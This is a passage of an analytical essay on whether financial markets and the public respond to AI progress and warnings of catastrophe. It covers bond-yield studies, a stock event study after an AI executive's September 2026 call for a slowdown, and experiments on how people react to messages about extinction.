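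The result held up in most checks. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors were rushing into Treasuries for safety, so that release alone could have distorted the result. Dropping any single date left the pattern much the same, although dropping certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. For longer bonds, the pattern remained after allowing for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. It also remained when the random dates were drawn from days when bond markets often move anyway, such as Fed meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.

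The dates are product launches, so these results reveal little about how investors respond to warnings. But they are evidence that people who trade safe government debt pay attention to progress in AI.

### What investors would have to believe

Yields fell, although they should have risen if faster progress made investors expect either great wealth or extinction. Taking the simple formula literally, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or lowered both by smaller amounts. The second number is twice the first because they set c at 2, which makes growth count double in the formula. Their model counts both extinction and a world of such abundance that money no longer matters as extreme outcomes, because future money is worthless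 in both.

Multiplied by 30 releases, these become a loss of 1.47 points of annual growth or a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. For the yearly probability to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at least that high, and a 2.93% yearly chance compounds to 59% over 30 years. Hardly any fund manager in 2022 can have thought it more likely than not that money would become worthless by 2052. The 30-year real rate at the end of that year, 1.6%, was also too low to reflect such a fear on top of ordinary impatience and growth, unless a strong desire to save against uncertainty was holding rates down. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and some of the assumptions implausible.

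Changing beliefs about extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation. An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same date would both be worthless after human extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones. Investors may also have begun to expect lower inflation in the long run.

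Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the fall in yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) concluded that they do not, because expecting either a boom or a disaster should have raised yields. In the 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility seriously, because releases move the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI. The two conclusions are compatible if investors expect AI to transform the economy in a way that the simple formula leaves out.

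### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, distinguishes people who own shares from people who rely on wages and hold safe savings. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, workers will expect to be poorer even while the economy booms, so they will save more and buy safe bonds, which lowers yields. In his calculations, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

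A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result. AI takes income away from workers in that model too, but households receive a share of the AI labour according to their wealth when it arrives, and interest rates rise substantially before then. The same economist found that rates could rise or fall under different reasonable assumptions about who gains from AI, which is a good reason not to treat a falling yield as proof that investors are calm.

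Ricardo Caballero, an economist whose model of an AI boom Andrews and Farboodi discuss, also thinks inequality matters, but his reason is that wealthy households save a larger share of their income. When AI shares soar, their owners have more to save, and the extra money pushes interest rates down. Low rates in turn support high share prices and cheap borrowing for data centres. On this account, yields can fall while most people expect to become better off.

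Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that Treasuries have become safer. Faster growth raises tax revenue, which makes the American government more likely to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi were able to test this idea more directly than the others. If it were right, the cost of insuring against an American default should have changed around releases, but it mostly didn't. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened after encouraging releases, because only government debt would have become safer, but it widened around disappointing ones instead.

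None of the three proposals explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi think those releases may not have been so disappointing. Metaculus also asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, and the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Perhaps investors learned something encouraging from nearly every release. But forecasters were already more than 95% sure by autumn 2023 that AI would reach that level before 2040, so the Metaculus evidence comes almost entirely from the first year.

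### Models that anyone can download

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) builds on the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study and adds many more open-weight (downloadable) models. The sample has 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the typical closed release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by roughly 10 basis points around the typical open one. Across all releases, the change was about zero.

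The open releases cancel out the implausibly large fall in yields, which makes the size of the effect much less puzzling. Open and closed models use similar technology, so the difference in how yields moved around their releases also undermines any explanation that depends on AI's abilities alone. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back, although that division is central to the 2026 revision. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, yields still fell around the encouraging releases, but the evidence was weaker.

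Some people in the industry think open models are much more dangerous than closed ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for years, has called releasing them "just sheer catastrophe", and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected everyone to see within a few years that it was unwise. If investors agreed, they would raise d after an open release and yields would rise, as Björkegren found. Yields would also rise if investors thought open models would spread the gains of AI more widely, or that many companies would borrow to build their own systems. We can't tell from bond prices which of these reasons applies, and Björkegren is more confident that yields move differently around open and closed releases than that they rise around open ones.

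### Which AI news affects shareholders' returns

Different harms from AI would hurt different companies, which share prices can show but the price of a Treasury can't. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a priced news factor, a measure of news for which more exposed shares earn a different average return than less exposed ones. If investors dislike a risk that they can't avoid by holding shares in many companies, they should demand a higher return on the shares it affects most.

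Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for words about AI alongside words about risk and found 7,787 matches. These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.7% in 2025. A computer program then grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 recurring topics. Shen read 20 leading articles from each topic and kept the 14 topics in which at least five of those articles discussed a real or possible harm from AI.

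The next step matched the topics with the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, by comparing the meaning of their words. Four of the seven categories received a match:

- privacy and security
- misinformation
- misuse by malicious people
- social and environmental harm, which includes job loss

No topic fell into the category for AI safety and failures, where loss of control would naturally belong. Some articles did cover this risk, including one with a headline about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, but they did not dominate any topic. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether news of catastrophic warnings affects share returns.

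For each of the four categories, Shen measured each day's coverage and subtracted the amount that the previous day's coverage would predict, calling the remainder the surprise. Shen then estimated how strongly each company's shares had moved with the surprises over the past three months, sorted the companies into five groups by this estimate, and recorded each group's returns the following month. Shen repeated this for 105 months, from April 2017 to December 2025.

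Only exposure to misinformation was consistently linked to returns. After adjustment for the usual influences on returns, such as company size, the most exposed shares earned 0.49–0.57% a month more than the least exposed, or roughly 6–7% a year. Shen also ran 30 versions of a second method, which used around 3,700 companies a month, and all of them gave a positive and statistically significant result. None of the 90 estimates for the other three categories was significant. The misinformation result also held in the years before ChatGPT.

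There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Before adjustment, the gap in returns was 0.43% a month, which could be chance. The sorting method worked in only 24 of 75 variations, and in only ten of those at the usual 5% level. More worryingly, in the month after Shen sorted the companies, the gap in exposure between the top and bottom groups was only about a twentieth of what it had been. Investors would be unlikely to demand an extra 6% a year for holding a share whose sensitivity to AI news may be gone by next month.

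"Misinformation" is also a misleading name for what Shen measured. The factor comes entirely from one topic, which covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Coverage peaked around the passage of the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, technology companies' voluntary safety promises and the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed in 2023 to work together on AI safety. Some earlier peaks concerned fake images and accounts, but most later ones were news about rules.

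Shen argues that such news tells companies what the law will require, so shares that gain from it suffer when the law is unclear, and investors want a higher return for that risk. The exposed companies were also those whose assets were growing fastest, which fits this argument because a company that is building a lot has more to lose from uncertain rules. However, the surprises had almost no correlation with a well-known index of uncertainty about economic policy, although that index covers far more than AI. Shen also measures how much the newspaper wrote, not whether the news made the rules clearer. A bill that might ban a company's product and a final law that permits it could produce the same number of articles, but the company's shareholders would want to respond in opposite ways.

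## Share prices on the days after public warnings

Shen's study covers a decade of newspaper coverage, so it cannot show what investors did when one executive gave one warning. An event study is designed for that. The full formula for the abnormal return is:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and a is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from the days before the event by plotting the share's daily returns against the market's and fitting a straight line by least squares. The line's slope is b, and its height at a market return of zero is a. Suppose the market returned −1%, 0% and 1% on three days, while the share returned −1.9%, 0.1% and 2.1%. The line through those points has a = 0.1 and b = 2. If the market then falls 0.5% on the day of a warning, the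 share should fall 0.9%. If the share instead falls 4%, its abnormal return is −3.1%.

Real studies use many more days. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame suggest 120, and the best-known guide to the method, by MacKinlay (1997), uses 250 in an example. According to EventStudyTools' *event study application blueprint*, the number makes little difference above about 100. The days must all come before the event, because a crash on the day of the warning would otherwise count as part of the share's normal behaviour. A simplified version, listed in the textbook chapter *Event Studies*, assumes that a is 0 and b is 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's.

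Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, recommends measuring share prices from the day the market first learns the news and keeping the period as short as possible, because each extra day allows other news to affect the price.

### Monday 14 September 2026

Amodei published his call to slow down on a Saturday, so investors in Asia were the first able to trade on it. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% during the day in Tokyo, while Japan's main share index lost 0.8%. In New York, the Philadelphia chip index, which covers 30 large semiconductor companies, was down 5.1% and the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.2% in an early Reuters report, published as The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development*. A later edition, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the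 alarm*, reported falls of 6% and 1.7%.

Most of the market then partly recovered, but the chipmakers did not. The Nasdaq Composite closed 147 points (0.56%) lower, and the S&P 500 lost 0.48%. The chip index closed down 5.9% and Nvidia 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026).

The table gives abnormal returns for that day, using the S&P 500 as the market and assuming that a is 0. The figures for hardware and software companies come from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Those for communication services, which include Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

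| Shares | Actual return | Abnormal return if b = 1 | Abnormal return if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | −5.9% | −5.4% | −4.9% |
| Computer hardware | −4.8% | −4.3% | −3.8% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| Communication services | +2.8% | +3.3% | +3.8% |
| Software | +3.3% | +3.8% | +4.3% |

Chip shares usually swing more than the market, so b = 2 is probably more realistic for them, but the choice makes little difference because the market barely moved. The large weight of AI companies in the S&P 500 also makes little difference. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, fell 0.4% that day, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026), and using it as the benchmark gives −5.5% for the chip index.

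It is less clear that −5.4% was unusual. Chip shares swung widely for much of 2026. The index lost 12% in two sessions in early July, which *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) attributed to investors moving from chip shares into software, the same pattern as on 14 September. If the index's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a move of at least 5.4 points in either direction should happen by chance on about one trading day in 140. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it should happen on about one day in 14.

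### What else happened that weekend

Crude oil rose nearly 5% early that Monday after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline following a drone attack, then lost most of the gain. RTTNews thinks American shares largely followed oil, which would explain why the Nasdaq Composite recovered more than half of its early loss, but not why the chip index closed near its lowest reading of the morning.

Bond yields are a weaker rival explanation than they first appear. The yield on ten-year Treasuries touched 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of a rate rise that Wednesday at about 90%. But the yield ended the day slightly lower, at 4.961%. Higher yields should also have hurt software companies, whose profits also lie years ahead, but software shares rose.

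The news about OpenAI's share offering is harder to separate from the warning. That same weekend, Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, citing safety. This probably contributed heavily to SoftBank's fall, because a large stake in a private company is difficult to sell. An event study cannot distinguish the effect of Altman's agreement with Amodei from that of his decision about the offering, because investors learned of both before trading opened in Tokyo.

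AI companies' heavy borrowing may explain why chip shares fell so far that Monday, but it cannot explain why they fell that day, because it was already known before the weekend. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the Swiss bank Swissquote, pointed out that the leases, debts and power contracts for data centres would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly than expected.

### Why a slowdown would hurt chipmakers

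Analysts talked about spending and hardly mentioned catastrophe. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson gave the clearest account in Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. He said that if AI keeps improving fast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will go on building data centres, and if progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from the ones they have. Nvidia would then lose sales, but its customers would have more cash. Amazon did something similar when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic.

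Prices that morning mostly fitted this account. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, but Amazon was down 1.6%. Prices were moving quickly, however, and Reuters reported that Meta was down more than 1.4% in early trading.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would let Meta, software companies and other developers catch up. This would also explain the rise in software shares, which had been falling because investors feared competition from AI companies. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the warning led investors to move money from some companies to others.

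Andrews and Farboodi's argument about share prices implies that fear of extinction should lower nearly all of them by a similar proportion. Such fear should also raise bond yields. Neither happened on 14 September, when the S&P 500 lost less than 0.5% and the ten-year yield fell slightly. A small rise in fear of extinction could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown.

Chip shares would also fall if investors shared Michael Burry's view that the warnings were a cover for slowing growth. They would sell Nvidia because they thought demand for AI was weakening, even without believing Amodei's warnings about danger. So the fall does not show that investors found Amodei sincere.

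Several analysts doubted that anyone would slow down. Deutsche Bank found it "difficult to imagine" companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead, and Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. An abnormal return of −5.4% would mean that investors had raised the probability of a real slowdown by 18 percentage points if they thought it would cut the value of chipmakers by 30%, or by 36 points if they expected a cut of only 15%. We cannot tell which from the fall alone, because it reflects both how likely investors think a slowdown is and how much damage they expect from one.

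### The recovery

Chip shares began to recover on Tuesday, when KC Rajkumar of Lynx Equity Strategies argued that the market had misread the essay. His checks with companies along the supply chain had found no cancelled orders or delayed deliveries, and he noted that Amodei had not asked anyone to build fewer data centres. He blamed bond yields and tensions with China for the weakness of chip shares, as finanzen.net's *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich* reported. His evidence about orders came too early to show much, because companies were unlikely to have cancelled orders within a day of the essay's publication.

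The Fed raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point on Wednesday, as expected. On Thursday Intel's shares rose 10% and AMD's 7%, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*. By the following Monday the Nasdaq Composite had reached a record close of 27,122, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). That was about 3% above its level before the essay. Kurschat (2026), in *Chip-Rally nimmt Fahrt auf*, attributed the recovery mainly to cheaper oil and lower yields and thought the safety debate had receded only temporarily.

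The result of the event study depends on when its window ends. Nvidia's abnormal return on 14 September was −2.9%, assuming a beta of 1. From the last close before the essay to the close on 28 September, Nvidia's shares rose by about 4.8% and the S&P 500 by about 0.3%, so the abnormal return was about +4.4%. Part of that gain came on the last day, when Nvidia announced the largest share buyback increase in corporate history. AMD closed at about $493 on 14 September and $607 two weeks later, a rise of 23%.

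MacKinlay's method assumes that rational investors put news into prices at once. If so, the first day is the best measure of the warning's effect, and the later gains reflect other news. But investors also kept learning about the warning, as Anthropic went ahead with its share offering and customers kept ordering chips. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from investors deciding that little would come of Amodei's proposal, and the rest from oil and interest rates. The share prices don't show how much each contributed.

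### Other warnings and other falls

One hypothesis is that share prices fall when a warning implies less spending or lower profits, and hardly move when it concerns catastrophe alone. Comparing 14 September with other days gives a rough test. The last column uses the simplified method, which sets a to 0 and b to 1.

| Date | News | Shares | Actual return | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
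| 30 May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction | Nvidia | +3.0% | 0.0% | +3.0% |
| 19 August 2025 | Altman had said that investors were overexcited about AI | Nvidia | −3.5% | −0.6% | −2.9% |
| 23 February 2026 | Citrini Research's scenario of mass job losses | American Express | about −7% | −1.0% | about −6% |
| 14 September 2026 | Amodei's call to slow down | Chip index | −5.9% | −0.5% | −5.4% |
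| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI's pause in training and shelved release | AMD | −3.7% | −0.8% | −3.0% |
| 5 November 2026 | Election results and a weak forecast from Qualcomm | Chip index | −12.2% | −4.4% | −7.8% |

The extinction statement, in which the heads of the leading laboratories compared AI with nuclear war, is the only warning here about catastrophe alone, and it fits the hypothesis. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time on the day the statement was published, though it closed below that. But Nvidia had forecast much higher sales six days earlier, and its shares were still rising on that news. American politicians had also just agreed to raise the limit on government borrowing, which removed the danger of a default. Most of the signatories had expressed such fears before, so investors had little new to respond to.

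Altman's remark in August 2025 concerned financial loss, and Nvidia's shares did fall afterwards, as the hypothesis predicts, but the timing makes the link uncertain. Reporters published the remark on a Friday, and the shares ended the following Monday about where they had been before it. They fell on the Tuesday, by which time investors were also reading about an MIT study that, according to ABC News, found that roughly 95% of businesses investing in AI had made no money from it. A researcher who followed Ekkayokkaya's rule would have dated the event to Friday or Monday and found almost no change in the share price.

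Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published its scenario on a Sunday in February 2026. It was an imagined report from 2028, in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumers stop spending and borrowers cannot repay their loans. Shares in American Express, which the report used as an example, fell on Monday along with those of other payment companies. Citrini did not claim to have discovered anything, so the fall is some evidence that a vivid story can move prices without new facts. But President Trump had announced new tariffs that weekend, which helps explain why the whole market fell.

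Late September should have provided a better test than Amodei's essay, because a leading laboratory actually slowed down. OpenAI disclosed that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and on 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved its next release on safety grounds. Chip shares mostly fell that day, with Intel losing more than 5%, but NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?* attributed the falls to selling after a strong week. AMD had also announced it was buying an AI start-up for $8.2 billion in its own shares, and a company's shares often fall when it pays for a purchase that way. For the market as a whole, La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) pointed to the ten-year yield, which had reached 5.23%, its highest since 2007. If investors cared about slowdowns as such, it is odd that the real one attracted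 less attention than the proposal. Perhaps they expected the pause to be short, or thought OpenAI would go on renting the same computers.

Chip shares fell much further on 5 November, when nobody had issued a notable warning about catastrophe. Democrats had done well in the midterm elections, including in states where many voters oppose data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could disrupt about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips In Free Fall*. Financial Express' *Chip stocks get hammered* quotes Melissa Brown of the software firm SimCorp, who thought investors were recognising that some newly elected politicians wanted to slow construction.

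This supports the part of the hypothesis about spending, though less strongly than it seems to. Investors already knew the election results on Wednesday, when the main indexes rallied. The crash came on Thursday, after the chip company Qualcomm published its forecast. Richter (2026), in *Bloodletting in Semiconductor Stocks*, blamed Qualcomm, adding that "There’s now always someone that did it." Neither the election results nor Qualcomm's forecast is a sufficient explanation by itself. Qualcomm mostly makes chips for phones, and its shares lost 9.5%, while those of SanDisk, which makes memory, lost 22.3%.

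The result for 5 November also depends heavily on the value of b, unlike the result for 14 September. The chip index had an abnormal return of −7.8% if b is 1, −3.4% if b is 2 and +1.0% if b is 3. The last figure would mean that chipmakers did slightly better than expected given the market's fall. Chipmakers were also large enough on 5 November to drag down the market used as the benchmark.

The clearest case of shares falling over lost profits may be 4 December, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target. By late morning Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had each lost between 7% and 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had lost 11%, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. Nvidia had troubles of its own, but AMD and Broadcom fell about as far. All three fell further than any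 of them did on the Monday after Amodei's essay, which discussed a hijacked internet.

One warning does not fit the hypothesis. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for legal limits on the speed of AI development, which could reduce his company's income. Anthropic's shares rose that day and for the next three days, to a record. Investors may have thought that Congress would not pass such a law, or that it would hurt Anthropic less than its rivals. They may also have been buying because the shares had become cheap.

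### Why a few days are weak evidence

People remember these particular days partly because share prices moved. Executives have warned about AI dozens of times since 2023, often with no visible market response, and leaving out those occasions would exaggerate the effect. A fair test would include every date that met a set rule, such as any public warning by the head of a frontier developer. Someone who had not seen the share prices would then sort the warnings into those about spending and those about catastrophe.

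Even a long list would contain fewer independent cases than it appears to. If all 30 companies in the chip index fell on the same Monday for the same reasons, they would count as closer to one observation than 30. And if 20 dates were tested at the usual 5% significance level, one would be expected to pass by chance.

It would also be difficult to estimate a and b for 2026. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains that the method assumes the days before the event were ordinary. The 120 trading days before 14 September go back to late March and include the attack on Hugging Face, the crash in chip shares in July, and Intel's rise from $43 to $142 and fall back to about $100. Intel gained an average of roughly 0.7% a day over those 120 days, and most of that would end up in a. The formula would then treat more than doubling in six months as normal for a share, and any fall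 after a warning would look larger by about half a percentage point or more.

The abnormal return also only describes prices, and the chapter *Event Studies* stresses that treating it as the effect of an event requires further assumptions. The call for a slowdown probably had some effect on 14 September, because oil and interest rates do not explain well why chipmakers and software companies moved differently that day. There is no comparably good evidence for the other days.

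An event study can also miss effects that take months. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) reported that by late November the chip index was 40.1% below its 2026 peak. The brokerage JM Financial blamed the fall on the cost of money, "the political permission to build" and the quality of the financing, and noted that voters had favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres. If executives' warnings had helped to turn voters against data centres, their largest effect on share prices would have come through those votes, long after the days an event study covers.

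## Polls and experiments on how the public responds to warnings

Whether executives' warnings helped turn voters against data centres depends partly on how much voters rely on elite cues (the positions of figures they know) when forming opinions about AI.

### The theory of elite cues

John Zaller gave the best-known account of how people use these cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on particular issues and usually put an answer together when a pollster asks. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people who follow the news receive more messages from politicians and other public figures. People tend to accept messages from figures they trust. When asked for an opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

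A Republican voter may trust both Senator Ted Cruz, who has called the risk of AI "scary as hell", and President Trump, who has called fears of AI a hoax. On Zaller's account, her answer to a pollster may depend on which of the two she heard more recently.

If all elites give the same warning, the model predicts that worry will spread through the whole public, fastest among those who follow the news. If party leaders disagree, the best-informed people should disagree most, because they know what their own side thinks. In a 2008 example from *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), 63% of well-informed Americans who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. The two issues have little in common except that party leaders had taken matching positions on them. Zaller concedes that these people might also have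 reasoned their way to similar conclusions.

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) describe experiments on public opinion about oil drilling and immigration. When participants learned that the parties were far apart, they followed their own party's endorsement more closely and paid less attention to the quality of the arguments. They were also more confident in their opinions. If AI risk becomes a party issue, better evidence of danger may persuade fewer people than it would today.

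Zaller came to think his book had exaggerated the power of elites. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Politicians also choose positions by guessing what the public already wants, so a senator who starts warning about AI after reading polls on data centres is following voters. In *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, Feldman, Huddy and Marcus add that people can sometimes judge information without any cue from elites, and that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not fit Zaller's model.

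### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI companies say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening, such as biased decisions and fake images. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

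The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. Participants still considered the present harms more likely.

The evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms is less clear. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating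 was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

These experiments measure how people react just after reading a few headlines, so they don't show whether the worry lasts a week or whether anyone acts on it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction came last in every demographic group. The paper offers three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

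Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, although nuclear war would also be a catastrophe that nobody had lived through. They answer that viewers knew the images of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, an accident that people could picture would increase fear of AI more than another statement by scientists would.

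Their data on internet searches point the same way. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through both open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to learn which messages work, but also a stake in the strategy they recommend.

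### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might have a larger effect than headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, a signatory of the MisAnthropic Statement, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took audience questions. Attendees answered the same survey before and after.

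Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose brackets, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported figures are based on the bracket midpoints, so the median can jump 20 points when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer both times.

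The people who said they had known least beforehand moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, which is plausible. But they asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone whose mind the talk had just changed might have concluded that they hadn't known much before. The "expert" row also includes only two people.

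Before Soares spoke, the audience's estimate was already ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably ready to believe it. Only about half of the 180 attendees completed both surveys, and there was no control group. People who have just heard an author argue for something may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and this design can't distinguish that from persuasion. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the result.

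### Experts who read a warning

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did use random assignment, and he chose an audience that would be harder to persuade. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI research or engineering, and 111 took part. Each read one of four texts, three of which were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

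Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text won't change. Some see AI as a tool that people control, while others see it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

The experiment was too small to establish that, since 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the warnings had moved experts' views by a quarter of a point, as the headlines moved the public's in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, Field would probably not have detected it. The experts' views also had less room to shift, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

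### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an elite cue. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines and kept the source constant. Field's four texts differed in both author and argument, so his participants' preference for Russell's could reflect Russell's reputation or his reasoning.

A proper test would give everyone the same warning and change only the name attached to it. This would help assess the view that AI companies' warnings are marketing, because people who suspect a sales pitch should discount a warning from an AI company. But the company's name could also make the warning more persuasive, since companies usually praise their products and one that calls its own product dangerous may sound unusually honest.

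Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an online experiment conducted in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults. It varied how visible an AI risk was and who presented it. The six sources included scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media and AI itself. Participants reported how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. Each of the 12 combinations of source and visibility had only about 53 people, and a Chinese audience may trust governments and companies differently from an American one.

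An online experiment on a less frightening subject, AI's effects on the environment, found that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Bad news raised support for regulation in both cases. The scientist was unnamed, though, so the result is weak evidence about famous messengers such as Musk or Trump, about whom many people have strong feelings.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

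In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the post drew more than 110 million views.

Others had left with similar warnings and reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, in which he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". Geoffrey Hinton was far better known than any of them when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

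View counts overstate how many people paid attention, because someone who scrolls past a post three times may count three times, and many never read to the end. Lichtenberg at one point mistakenly treats the views as "over 100 million accounts". Still, the gap of about 18 to 1 with Leike's post is too large to result from how views are counted.

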